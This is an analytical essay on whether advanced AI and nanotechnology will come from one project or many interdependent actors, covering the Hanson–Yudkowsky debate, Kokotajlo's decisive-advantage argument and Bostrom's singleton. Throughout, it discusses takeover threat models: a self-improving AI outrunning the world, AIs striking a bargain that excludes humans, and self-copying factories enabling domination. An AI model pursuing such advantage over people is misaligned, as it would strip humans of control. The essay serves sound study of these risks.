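# Whether advanced technology comes from many interdependent actors or from one project

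## The question and its terms

People who write about the long-term future of technology have argued since the 1990s over who will build the most powerful machines. Some expect one small group working largely on its own, while others expect many firms and governments that depend on one another. The machines they have in mind are mostly artificial intelligence more capable than people, brain emulations (detailed computer models of scanned brains that behave as the originals did) and factories that assemble goods atom by atom. The dispute is as much about politics as engineering, because a group that built such machines well before anyone else might be able to dictate terms to the rest.

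The economist Robin Hanson described both possibilities in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999). In the first, which he called a local singularity, a small country or a large company makes a sudden advance that makes the next one easier. This repeats so fast, and at first so quietly, that the group is strong enough to take over before anyone can stop it. In the second, the world economy "grows together". For instance, smaller chips keep getting harder to design, but a richer world can afford to spend more on designing them. Hanson thought that futurists favoured the first possibility too much because they underestimate how much everyone now depends on the division of labour. He sent an early version of the paper to the Extropians, a mailing list of technological optimists, in September 1999.

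The best-known round of the argument came in late 2008, when Hanson debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on a blog they shared. Yudkowsky's institute later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013); "foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself very quickly. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, and asked readers to judge its business plan as a venture capitalist would. UberTool plans to use a set of tools to improve those same tools, keep the main improvements to itself, and stay closed until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to believe that this had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the computer mouse and working hypertext in 1968. Engelbart understood that computers could help people build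 better computer tools, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team displaced nobody. Yudkowsky answered that a machine able to rewrite its own code can use each gain to improve the thing that produces the gains, which Engelbart's programmers could not do with their own brains.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence more likely than not within a century. They disagreed about a *local takeoff*, a rise in capability so concentrated in one project that it outgrows the rest of the world. Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he understood Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%. UberTool would be a local takeoff if its plan worked. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) quotes another example from Hanson's book *The Age of Em*,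 in which one AI system and a small supporting team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, then find a big innovation in software architecture.

### Builders, suppliers and holders of power

"One group or many?" combines several questions: how many groups build the technology, how many control the inputs it needs, and how many hold power once it exists. The answers can differ.

One company designs, assembles and sells an airliner, while hundreds of other firms make its engines, tyres and instruments. The company is a single *project*, meaning a group under one command that develops a technology and decides what to do with it, but it relies on many other firms for inputs. If the engine maker stops delivering, the assembly line stops, and the engine maker in turn needs aircraft to put its engines on. This is *interdependence*, in which each actor needs inputs from others that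 it could replace only at great cost. During his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson listed interdependence among the things that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. He reasoned that when firms need inputs from each other, some of the winner's gains go to its suppliers, and competitors stay closer together.

Suppose instead that a dozen AI laboratories have separate owners and train rival models, but all order their processors from the same chip maker. The chip maker may matter more than the laboratories, because it can decide who can build models at all. The industry would still look healthy and competitive to someone who considered only the laboratories.

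The number of powers at the end is also a separate question from the number of builders. The United States built the first atomic bomb in a single secret project, and Kokotajlo (2019) notes in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that the Soviet Union needed four more years to make its own. The world thus had two nuclear powers fairly soon, and the United States did not take it over in the meantime. By contrast, many workshops and firms built the Industrial Revolution, yet a handful of technologically advanced nations then carved up most of the world between them.

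In his exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky raised a bleaker possibility. Many AI projects might keep pace with one another, trade improvements, strike a bargain that excludes humans, and take off together. There would be many builders, but people would have no power. Hanson's case for interdependence is primarily about building and supply. Anyone who finds it reassuring about power must also assume that the builders will keep needing the rest of us, or at least keep checking each other.

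### Locality is not speed

Hanson expected rapid growth across the whole economy, but denied that one AI system would grow much faster than everything around it. The world economy doubled roughly every thousand years before industry, and about every fifteen years over the last century or so. Hanson projected from this record of accelerations that the next transition would take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to month. Much of this literature sorts opinions into "fast takeoff" and "slow takeoff", and usually places Hanson among the slow. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a table on a personal wiki, has a row called "Hansonian slow takeoff". The label is misleading, because he projected growth far faster than today's.

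In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky sketched the opposing scenario as a "collective FOOM". In it, a large and varied population of AIs, each better than people in its own domain, trade knowledge and skills widely. No single system could do all the work, and the gains spread through a global economy of suppliers and partners. Growth looks like compound interest with a much shorter doubling time. He thought this scenario unlikely, largely because differently built AIs would find it hard to exchange what they have learned. He also rejected the smooth curve, arguing that once computers do the research, progress should be faster than exponential. This objection about speed is separate from his first, which is about whether the gains stay in one place.

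Kokotajlo considered the reverse combination, in which progress is gradual but one project still wins. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has a slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster, and many people infer from it that no single project will pull far ahead of the others. Kokotajlo replied that if history runs that much faster, a lead of four months to three years could give as much advantage as a thirty-year lead did in the industrial era. He gave at least a 30% chance that one project would end up able to dominate the world if it chose to.

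| | One project ends far ahead | Progress stays shared |
|---|---|---|
| **Very fast** (a jump within days, or an economy that doubles within weeks) | Yudkowsky in 2008: an AI that rewrites itself outruns everyone | Hanson in 2008: the whole economy speeds up and no one system runs far ahead |
| **More gradual** (the Industrial Revolution, ten to a hundred times faster) | Kokotajlo in 2019: the leading project hoards its discoveries (he later withdrew a key step) | Christiano: many companies advance close behind one another |

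The rows are approximate. If an industrial economy doubles every fifteen years, Christiano's slogan implies a doubling time between eight weeks and eighteen months, and the low end is close to Hanson's one month. Christiano's cell also needs a qualification, because he doubted that an individual company could pull far ahead but accepted that a major nation might gain enough of a lead to win a war easily. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* suggests that Kokotajlo's cell may be unstable, because a project with that much of an advantage could probably turn it into a sudden jump soon afterwards.

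### Lead and leakage

A *lead* is the time a follower needs to reach what the leader can do now. The American lead over the Soviet Union in atomic weapons was about four years. *Leakage* is the spread of know-how from one developer to others through publication, copying, hiring or theft, and it is usually why leads shrink. As Kokotajlo remembers it, England passed laws to keep its early industrial machinery in the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the blueprints out. Leakage doesn't always eliminate a lead, though. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took about four years to catch up.

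The definition measures a lead in time, which matters a good deal. Kokotajlo's original argument relied on a simple model in which projects discover ideas and either publish or hoard them. The leader can use its own hoard plus everything public, so its advantage over the second-best project keeps growing. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he reported that he had confused the number of hoarded ideas with the time a rival needs to catch up. If the leader has 90 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds 30 a year, the lead is three years. If everyone then works ten times faster, the same 90 ideas give a lead of less than four months.

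He compared projects that share nothing with each other to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds. If nine-tenths of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, this acts like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the time gap shrinks dramatically. A leader that produces only a small share of general progress therefore tends to lose its lead as progress speeds up, even if nobody steals anything.

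Kokotajlo concluded that his main argument had failed, but he still thought domination was possible. He guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to dominate. When a commenter asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas after all, he allowed that it might. If it does, the correction weakens his argument less. Nobody in the exchange had data that could settle the question.

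### Decisive strategic advantage and singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the two terms for the far end of the scale. One is *decisive strategic advantage*, a technological or other superiority large enough to allow complete world domination. Kokotajlo gives a hypothetical example. He guesses, while noting that he is no historian, that the Germany of 1939 would have had around a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. Germany had no such advantage over its actual contemporaries, who combined and defeated it. The term describes an ability, and whoever has it may be too cautious or too scrupulous to use it, or may try and fail.

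Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Both a world dictatorship and a democratic world republic whose people pursue quite different goals would qualify.

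A decisive lead in AI could produce a singleton, since the leader could use its superiority to stop anyone else from catching up. Bostrom also describes how governments might create one by agreement because they need it to solve a common problem, perhaps after a catastrophe. The League of Nations and the United Nations, though much weaker than a singleton, came out of the world wars. A singleton could therefore exist even if no single project built the technology, and one project could succeed without creating a singleton, as happened when the United States built the atomic bomb in 1945.

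### A coalition is not a crowd

Hanson's web of firms and states is a crowd. Its members trade with and copy each other, and often need each other, but each decides for itself. A *coalition* is several firms or governments that keep separate ownership but make some decisions jointly. The Allies of the Second World War, for example, kept their own armies and treasuries but settled their main strategy together.

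Many interdependent actors and a single project can look alike from outside, with the same companies, contracts and flow of parts, but they differ when somebody wants to stop. If five laboratories all believe the next model is dangerous but act independently, a laboratory that pauses loses ground, and its suppliers sell to the other four. All five may therefore carry on even though each would rather stop. If they have a binding agreement, a joint decision to stop holds for all of them. Bostrom lists arms races among the problems that may have no solution in a world with many independent agencies at the top, and dependence on common suppliers does not by itself change that.

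Actors that can stop together can also act together against outsiders. Kokotajlo remarks that one can think of a successful coalition as just another project, so it too could gain a decisive strategic advantage. He wonders whether the entire world economy would then be a project that already has one. That seems a poor fit to him, because almost everyone takes part in the economy, whereas only a few people would control even a broad AI coalition. This distinction is sensible because the number of actors depends on whose decisions bind the others. A coalition is one actor in the matters it decides jointly and several actors in everything else.

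Some cases fall between many actors and one project. Hanson's list, in the debate with Yudkowsky, includes competitors that own large shares in each other, and Yudkowsky added compacts, which are binding agreements to share the proceeds of a risky venture. Either would make a firm mind less if its rival won. But a promise to share the money afterwards gives a firm no say in what its rival builds or when it stops, so firms linked only in this way still count as many actors.

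Bostrom defines a singleton more loosely. He would count all advanced cultures together as one if they came to hold fundamentally the same values, even if they made no joint decisions. That definition is too broad for the question of who can restrain whom, because actors who merely happen to agree have no way to hold each other to anything once they stop agreeing.

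## Why the division of labour favours many builders

Hanson began his case against a single winner by asking why people are rich. For most of human history, a band of a few dozen people made nearly everything it used. Towns later filled with specialists, and in the last few centuries whole regions have specialised and traded with each other. A product in a shop today often comes from a distant factory, which bought its parts from other distant factories. Hanson thought the gains from this specialisation were far larger than the cost of shipping, because specialists who work near each other get better at their specialty much faster.

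*Autarky* means self-sufficiency: producing what one needs without trading partners. In "Dreams of Autarky", Hanson claimed that futurists expect far too much of it. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People are rich because they specialise and trade.
2. Progress in each field draws on progress in all the others.
3. A group with few outside contacts therefore improves more slowly.
4. So a project that cuts itself off will fall behind the world it hopes to overtake.

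A laboratory with a brilliant idea for faster chips may still have to wait for others to develop better lenses, purer silicon and cheaper electricity. Hanson thought a lone project could win only if its technology met two conditions. First, progress in the field would have to depend only on advances in that field, which a small group could keep producing at will. Second, great progress in that field alone would have to be enough to take over the world. He wrote that no such technology had yet appeared.

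### How far the argument reaches

Hanson supports the claim about isolation with one sentence of history, that smaller regions grew more slowly when regions had little contact, and he gives no figures. The claim is plausible, but this evidence doesn't separate the effect of isolation from the effect of size, because a tribe on a remote island is both small and cut off. A larger group should lose less by isolating itself. A team in a basement would lose access to almost all of the world's work, while an alliance with half the world's output would keep that half, probably including specialists in most fields. The argument is therefore much stronger against a small secret team, the case Hanson cared about, than against a superpower.

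Self-sufficiency has also worked when technology was simple. European farmers could settle the Americas because farming communities already made most of what they needed, and their methods worked on similar land. A space colony would have to make nearly everything itself except information. Hanson pointed out that self-sufficient colonies under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier, yet hardly anyone wants to build one.

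Hanson conceded that a high degree of autarky is physically possible, but doubted that people would choose it once they had weighed what they would lose. Small isolated groups are getting more capable, but so are small connected groups, and he expected the connected ones to stay far ahead. His argument is about economic gain, however, and a government that fears an embargo, or a group that values secrecy above money, might accept slower progress. Hanson didn't say how much slower it would be, which matters a lot. An actor with a head start could tolerate progress 5% slower than everyone else's, but probably not 50% slower.

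A project can also buy chips, read journals and hire graduates while publishing nothing itself. Such a project keeps most of the benefits of the division of labour, and Hanson's four steps do not imply that it will fall behind.

When Hanson reposted parts of the essay during the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky argued that automating one operation while people still do the others brings only a marginal improvement, because the line can't run at full speed and the firm still needs a human resources department. He said the large gain comes when the last person leaves, and he expected this to happen gradually, as was already happening in DNA sequencing. Hanson agreed that it would be gradual, but replied that a highly automated factory need not make its own inputs. Different groups could each automate one stage of production and ship the results to each other.

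Yudkowsky offered computing as a counterexample. Sending data to a distant specialised processor costs very little, yet the typical computer did its hard calculations on its own chips. Hanson answered that computing and manufacturing had had time to adapt to present circumstances, and that nobody knew which way those circumstances would change. He was right that automation does not by itself produce self-sufficiency. But it could still make self-sufficiency cheaper, and his reply gives no reason to think it won't. The extreme case would be a factory that builds copies of itself from raw chemicals.

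### The self-sufficient tribe

Hanson also thought futurists get this wrong because human minds evolved in small, self-sufficient tribes, so people picture the future's political and economic unit as such a tribe, perhaps without noticing. He saw the same habit in plans for space colonies, private legal systems and software with human common sense, in anarchist and green communities, and in the many fictional utopias set on islands or in hidden valleys. He added that most people are surprisingly willing to restrict foreign trade because they don't realise how much of their wealth depends on it.

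Even if he was right about the habit, the belief it produces could still be true. The reading on a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is no evidence of the room's temperature, but the room may well be at 20 degrees. Likewise, if tribal habits would make futurists expect lone winners whatever the facts were, the number of futurists who expect them is no evidence either way, and their arguments still need an answer.

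Even this limited use of the theory requires evidence that futurists in general lean towards self-sufficiency. Hanson cites a set of visions that all assume it, but he chose them for that reason. He didn't count the futurists who dreamed of world government or planet-wide networks instead, so it is hard to tell whether the general lean exists.

Hanson recognised the danger in this kind of argument. He noted that critics could dismiss his own circle's belief in cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) as wishful thinking, and he presented the dream of autarky as a bias on "our" side. He thought that correcting for this bias would make the expected changes only somewhat less dramatic. *In bias, meta is max* (Hanson, 2008) discusses a review in the journal *Science* which found that people readily see bias in others but deny it in themselves.

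In the debate later that year, Hanson remarked that a future driven by brilliant insights was flattering to "Einstein wannabes", and Yudkowsky thought Hanson's models had an economist's outlook built into them. Both remarks may be fair, but neither helps to decide whether one project could outpace the others.

### UberTool and Engelbart

UberTool, the imaginary company from the start of the debate, plans to keep its main improvements secret but can still buy from the outside world. To explain why anyone might invest in it, Hanson described how tools improve each other. One kind of tool aids another if people use the first to improve the second. These links can form a loop, in which A aids B, B aids C, and C aids A. If the loop is short and the links are strong, the tools can improve together very quickly for a while, which Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. Most storms soon run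 out, and by his count no more than three in human history had a large and lasting effect on the growth of the world economy. UberTool would have to start another one and keep it inside a single firm.

Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would need an invention of the same order as animal or human brains. He thought that farming, which Hanson usually includes among the great transitions, was too low a standard. He would also distrust an UberTool that talked about return on investment, since people who believed in such a plan wouldn't act that way.

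Hanson chose Douglas Engelbart as his test case because Engelbart had nearly everything the plan called for. In a 1962 paper, Engelbart proposed using computers to raise human intellectual powers. He knew in some detail what the tools would look like, and he led a skilled team for many years. Yet the team's tools did not make it radically productive, even at improving those tools. If foreseeing the technology early were enough, the team should have advanced much faster than everyone else.

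Hanson doubted it would have made much difference if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and seen a modern computer. A tool needs a few key insights, but it also needs thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. The idea of a word processor can be described on one page, but working out what should happen when the printer jams, or when two people edit the same file, takes years of complaints from users.

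This is a rather weak test because it is a single case, Engelbart lost most of his funding, and he gave a famous public demonstration of work that UberTool would have hidden. Hanson also acknowledged that Engelbart never suggested his team might take over the world. Still, the case left a fair question for those who worried about a small AI project: why is their scenario reasonable if UberTool's plan is not?

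Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed even if he had tried to be UberTool, and blamed a weak feedback loop. His earlier post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* described a cycle as connecting "the output pipe to the input pipe" in a way that can repeat. The effect depends on how much of each gain comes back as a further gain. He borrowed the letter *k* from nuclear physics, where it stands for the average number of new fissions each fission causes. A chain reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

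Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's *k* was far below 1 because most of the work of invention happens in parts of the brain that a keyboard cannot affect. Suppose Engelbart expected cutting and pasting text to make a writer 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's work is struggling with the typewriter. The real gain would then be 2%, and typing faster does not give a person better ideas for the next tool. Yudkowsky compared this to an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Engineers can run it on its own code and perhaps make it 50% faster, but only once, because the change does not make it any better at finding improvements.

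He also considered a team whose 50% boost in productivity leads to a further 10% and then a further 1%. Together, these gains make the team about two-thirds more productive (1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01 ≈ 1.67). That is an excellent result for a company, but it is far too small to match an outside world with a thousand times as many brains.

Yudkowsky also calculated how much a team gains from becoming more productive when it creates only part of the progress it uses. If a team creates 1% of that progress and becomes 50% more productive, its overall progress speeds up by only 0.5%. In general, the speedup is the share of progress the team creates multiplied by its productivity gain. With the same 50% gain, a team that creates 30% of its progress speeds up by 15%, and only a team that creates nearly all of it speeds up by nearly 50%. A software group buys its processors from a chip maker and its electricity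 from a utility, and it can't apply its new methods to producing either.

This is close to what Hanson had been arguing. Both men thought that a small team that depended on a large outside world could not advance faster than that world. Yudkowsky inferred that a project has to carry out as many as possible of the processes behind its progress itself. He believed an AI could do this, because a tool that was itself a mind might take over the intellectual work now done by thousands of outside engineers. Hanson expected an AI to need thousands of small insights from outside, like any other tool. Both theories predict that Engelbart would fail, so his failure isn't evidence for either man's view of AI over the other's.

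### What pulls competitors apart

Hanson then asked, more generally, how much better the best product will be than the rest when several firms compete to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone. He listed factors and invited additions. Yudkowsky agreed with everything on the list and suggested more. Hanson then added many of these to his list, so the credits below are approximate. The grouping by effect is not in the original.

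| Effect on the gap | Factor | How it works | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widens it | Unequal resources | Competitors with more to spend do better | Hanson |
| Widens it | Cumulative advantage | Past wins make the next win easier | Hanson |
| Widens it | Grabbing first | Taking and defending a resource costs much less than it is worth | Hanson |
| Widens it | Effort | Results drift apart when competitors work longer or spend more before the contest ends | Hanson |
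| Widens it | Lumpy design | Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Hanson |
| Widens it | Legal barriers | The law stops rivals sharing standards, information or inputs | Hanson |
| Widens it | Structure variance | Rivals build on very different designs | Yudkowsky |
| Widens it | Recursivity | A competitor's output quickly becomes an input to its own next round | Yudkowsky |
| Widens it | Exclusivity | Only one competitor can hold the resource, such as captured computers | Yudkowsky |
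| Narrows it | Interdependence | Suppliers share in the winner's gains | Hanson |
| Narrows it | Leaks | Rivals copy the best | Hanson |
| Narrows it | Shared standards | Rivals can understand and use what leaks | Hanson |
| Narrows it | Antitrust | Society, or the other competitors together, limits the winner | Both |
| Narrows it | Many niches | Each competitor adapts to a different niche, and all may survive | Hanson |
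| Narrows it | Shared values | Rivals who care less about being first share more information | Yudkowsky |
| Narrows it | Compacts | Rivals bind themselves to share the proceeds | Yudkowsky |
| Narrows it | Low ambition | Some competitors do not want a superior position | Yudkowsky |
| Narrows it | Reproduction | A successful competitor splits into several that develop differently | Yudkowsky |
| Depends | Number of competitors | The best is less far ahead of the second best, but further ahead of the average | Hanson |
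| Depends | Cross-ownership | Firms that own shares in each other tolerate larger gaps but also share more information | Hanson |
| Depends | Sensitivity to quality | Buyers may all go to the best product or hardly notice the difference | Hanson |
| Depends | Network effects | Users want the product that others use, whatever its quality | Hanson |

Of the factors, lumpy design connects most directly to Engelbart. Suppose a product can score up to 100 points and its makers get each design choice right half the time, by chance. With four choices worth 25 points each, scores typically land about 25 points above or below the average of 50. With 400 choices worth a quarter point each, the typical deviation is only 2.5 points, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out. Competitors are therefore likely to stay close together when a technology needs thousands of small insights.

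But this holds only if the competitors are equally good at choosing. A team that gets 60% of the 400 small choices right while its rivals get 50% will finish about ten percentage points ahead almost every time. Having many small choices makes it unlikely that a competitor will get far ahead by luck, but it doesn't stop one that is consistently smarter, which is what Yudkowsky was worried about.

As the number of competitors grows, the leader's margin over the runner-up tends to shrink, but its lead over the average competitor tends to grow. If results follow a bell curve, the better of two competitors beats the other by 1.13 standard deviations on average (the standard deviation is the usual measure of spread). With ten competitors, the winner beats the runner-up by only 0.54, but its lead over the average rises from 0.56 to 1.54.

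Most of Hanson's factors are about product quality, but anyone worried about domination cares about what the winner gets. Network effects and sensitivity to quality matter because they can give almost the whole market to a slightly better product. Two search engines might give nearly identical results and still have 90% and 10% of the users.

The factors on the list aren't weighted, so the list can't settle the argument. Yudkowsky focused mostly on structure variance, recursivity and the way self-improvement adds to cumulative advantage. He thought these explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and that he didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. He also concluded from the list that people who fear one competitor will dominate should promote the factors that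 narrow the gap, while those who care mainly about the quality of the best product should want the opposite.

Past changes in growth are a rough check on this argument. In his June 2008 post *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson counted about four times when a faster mode of growth appeared: animal brains some 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about ten thousand years ago, and industry about two hundred years ago. His post *History of Transition Inequality* considers how much the pioneers gained each time. The first lineage, which was probably tiny, came to dominate the metabolism of life on Earth. Human ancestors went through bottlenecks in which at most a few thousand individuals gave rise to everyone alive now. The first farmers also gained, but far less.

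Hanson attributed the change to information leaking much more easily, partly because of shared standards. This makes sense, since a hunter can watch a farmer and plant some seeds, but a species can't copy a rival's better brain. He thought the change was a good sign for the future. But four transitions are very few, and the prediction depends on which of them AI resembles. Others will pick up AI if building it is like learning to farm, but the first lineage may take almost everything if it is like evolving a better brain. So it matters a great deal whether one AI can use what another has learned.

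### Can AI systems trade what they learn?

Yudkowsky thought that AI projects mostly could not share what their systems had learned. No developer in 2008 could buy ready-made knowledge and plug it into a new program. A chess programmer could get databases of past games, but the program still had to learn from that raw data itself. If two AIs each see an apple for the first time and form their own concepts of it, their thoughts are in effect "written in a different language", even if both run the same code. At conferences on general AI, he saw designs so different that he found it hard to imagine any two of the systems exchanging what they had learned. Cheaper computing would make the problem worse, because sharing the data and redoing the learning would become easier than translating the results.

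He expected the same barrier to keep AIs from trading improvements to their code. An AI can change its own program much more easily than it can sell the change to an AI built on a different one. A system clever enough to understand and adapt a differently built AI's improvements could already do AI research, and he expected a takeoff to have begun by then. He allowed that designers might build a family of similar AIs specifically to trade with each other, and that translation would probably not hold up superintelligences for long.

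Yudkowsky also doubted that AIs would specialise enough to need each other. He compared the brain to an economy whose parts pass information along production lines, so that each human ability is the final product of much shared work. An AI that could do biology research but nothing else would be like an economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs. On this view, the division of labour that Hanson starts from takes place inside one mind, which has no need of trading partners. In 1999 Hanson had predicted that software would collectively become much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to build a single program that could pass for human in conversation. Today's general-purpose chatbots fit that prediction badly.

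Hanson replied in "Shared AI Wins" that almost every technology starts out in a wide variety of styles and later settles on one that then seems obvious. Early motorists could buy steam cars, and some cities sent mail through pneumatic tubes. The variety is greatest while a technology is only imagined. Once people build it, they learn what works, and the advantages of scale and of using what others use lock in the popular design. He therefore read the clash of designs at AI conferences as a sign of an immature field full of visionaries. Commercial developers, he argued, try much harder to match standards and share sources, and loners who start from scratch rarely beat them.

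Hanson's example of the right attitude was Cyc, a long-running project whose staff type common-sense facts into a database by hand. He didn't insist that Cyc would succeed, but he was sure that AI would need an enormous amount of content. He called the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture "pure fantasy". A later review, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, concludes that Hanson was right about standard designs and sharing, and that Yudkowsky was right about Cyc.

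In the comments, Yudkowsky asked whether a baby gets raw data or data that its parents have processed. Hanson said it gets both, along with a genetic inheritance that guides which patterns it looks for. By content he meant anything that helps a mind direct its attention well, not just facts such as the capital of France. Yudkowsky said this was much like his own picture of an AI, except that his would start with less built in and work out more for itself. Their remaining difference seems to be one of degree, about how much a new mind must inherit from others and how much it can rediscover with little effort.

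When Hanson summed up his side, he framed the crux as a distinction between a system's content, meaning its small, separable features, and its architecture, meaning its most important and least separable features. If AIs improve mostly by accumulating content, and developers with real customers use common standards, the whole sector can grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead. To win, a single project would need a long run of powerful architectural insights, each making it just strong enough to find the next. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it about a million times, and Hanson thought even that would be nowhere near enough. In the AI research he had looked at, he saw only endless rearrangements of a few old ideas, in systems with far too little content. In a comment on another post, Yudkowsky told him that people should first ask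 whether compact insights exist, and then, as a separate question, whether anyone is likely to find them in reasonable time.

Hanson's answer also relies on laboratories releasing their work, which common standards don't guarantee. If every laboratory uses the same architecture, each can easily absorb what the others release. But a leader that stops publishing can still learn from everyone else, and the standards then help it as much as they help its rivals.

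## How one group could stop needing the others

A leader that hides its discoveries still buys chips, electricity and equipment from others. In "Total Nano Domination", a November 2008 post, Yudkowsky considered how a group might stop needing to buy such things. His example was the nanofactory, a machine that builds things atom by atom, of the kind the engineer Eric Drexler had described. He chose it because he thought it was a simpler and less worrying case than AI.

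### A factory that contains its own suppliers

A firm, like Engelbart's team, can improve only what it makes itself. The team could have built its own chip plant and power station at great expense, but it would then have had to match the chip maker and the electricity company at their own trades.

A nanofactory would remove much of this difficulty. Atoms of a given kind are all alike, so a machine that builds with atoms is surrounded by what Yudkowsky called "perfectly machined spare parts". If it can make solar cells, it can also supply its own power. Its owner can then improve every stage of production, and each improvement helps with the next. Better solar cells, for example, can power more nanofactories, which can build more solar cells. The group's improvements could compound independently of the world economy.

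He illustrated the difference with objects sent back in time. Someone who received a modern computer in 1950, full of software but with no record of later science, probably couldn't take over the world with it, because the computing industry relies on chip factories that didn't exist then. A nanofactory with a library of designs for fusion generators and surveillance bacteria might be enough, since it could copy itself. If the nanofactory also contained a brain emulation to do the research, he thought the world might end in about five minutes.

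Races between such groups would be unstable. Today, when a laboratory demonstrates a 50% better battery, somebody still has to build a plant to make it, which gives rivals time to learn about it. If every state could rebuild its weapons at once, the same demonstration could start a military crisis, because a defence chief might have five minutes before the other side's weapons all used the new battery.

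Yudkowsky then argued against the simplest version of his own story, in which a hundred groups are working on self-copying machines and one succeeds a week before the rest. That group could copy factories, but someone would still have to design and debug the weapons, or other means of governing, that it needed. A week might not be enough for that, even though the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas had calculated that some self-copying machines could spread across the Earth in two days. Programmers already control every bit in a computer, but it still takes millions of them around the world to make computers do what people want.

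He also conceded that self-replication comes by degrees. A machine may make 25%, 50%, 90% or 99% of itself and still need one expensive computer chip from outside. If twenty-five countries are racing and share some of their results, no country will suddenly have a self-copying factory while the rest have nothing. By the time one country's machines can build themselves from raw materials around them, many others will have machines that build themselves from prepared feedstock, and the old nuclear missiles will still deter an attack. He was willing to believe in this gradual progress, but insisted that a world of such factories would need additional stabilising forces, even if all the actors started level.

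Hanson's reply that automated groups could still specialise and ship parts to each other also applies here. A group with a nanofactory will cut itself off only if making everything on the spot is cheaper or safer than buying from specialists. In the comments on the post, Hanson worked out that a sudden winner would have to produce everything on site with little loss of efficiency, and double its output in much less time than its lead. Yudkowsky answered that output mattered less if the product was thought. He guessed that a cubic metre of nanocomputers and a megawatt of electricity could run more emulated researchers than a living team had members, so he thought the number of computers was what mattered, though the group would still have to get them from somewhere.

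### The last expensive chip

A group makes a share *a* of its inputs, measured by cost, and buys the rest. Suppose it gets better at making its own inputs while the prices of those it buys stay the same. Even if its own inputs came to cost nothing, it would still pay 1 − *a* of its original total cost, so that total can fall by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *a*).

| Share made in-house | Fall in total cost if that share becomes ten times cheaper | Fall in total cost if that share becomes free |
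|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

If a group goes from making 10% of its inputs itself to making 50%, the limit on its gains rises only from about 1.1 times to 2 times, whereas going from 90% to 99% raises it from 10 times to 100. A steady increase in self-sufficiency could therefore make little difference for years and then a large one. But a group that makes 99% of its own inputs, and makes them ten times more cheaply, still gains only a factor of about nine. To get near 100, it must be almost wholly self-sufficient and also cut its production costs by far more than a factor of ten.

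This calculation assumes fixed proportions: each unit of output always takes the same quantity of each input, as a car needs four wheels however cheap engines become. The limit is looser if one input can replace some of another. Suppose a laboratory spends half its budget on software and half on chips. If software becomes free but the laboratory needs as many chips as before, its costs halve. If the better software also lets it do the same work with a tenth of the chips, its costs fall by a factor of 20. In the textbook case called Cobb-Douglas, software and chips can replace each other just easily enough that the laboratory always spends half its budget on each, whatever their prices. Making software 100 times cheaper then cuts total costs tenfold, and further drops in its price would keep reducing costs without limit.

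Computer engineers know the fixed-proportions case as Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, found that human review became the slowest step as Claude wrote more of the company's code. Anthropic could substitute Claude for the human reviewers, but it would then have to trust code that no person had read.

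An input's share of the cost is a poor guide to whether its supplier can halt production. A chip may account for 1% of a machine's cost, but if it has no substitute, a supplier who withholds it stops all production. The supplier can also raise the chip's price as the machine's other inputs get cheaper, and so collect much of the savings.

### What a four-month lead is worth

A group that wants to build its own supply chain has to stay ahead of the others while it does so. Suppose a follower reaches each level of capability four months after the leader. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is always twice as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 16 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, the leader is over 100,000 times as capable. In general, the leader's advantage is 2 raised to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time.

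These figures assume that the lead stays at four months as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo's correction in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* implies that the lead will usually shrink if most of the leader's progress comes from outside. If the doubling time and the lead both fall from four months to one, the leader is still only twice as capable. A group that does nearly all its own research is much more likely to keep its lead. "Capability" is also imprecise here, because a group that can do 100,000 times more calculation doesn't have 100,000 times as many ships.

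In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared the leading project's head start with the length of the takeoff, meaning the time machines need to get from roughly human intelligence to something far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, a project that is a few months ahead can finish before its nearest rival starts, and then disable the rival. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together. Bostrom also looked at the lags in earlier races for strategically important technologies. The four years between the American and Soviet atomic bombs, for example, would cover all of a takeoff that lasted months, but only a small part of one that lasted thirty years.

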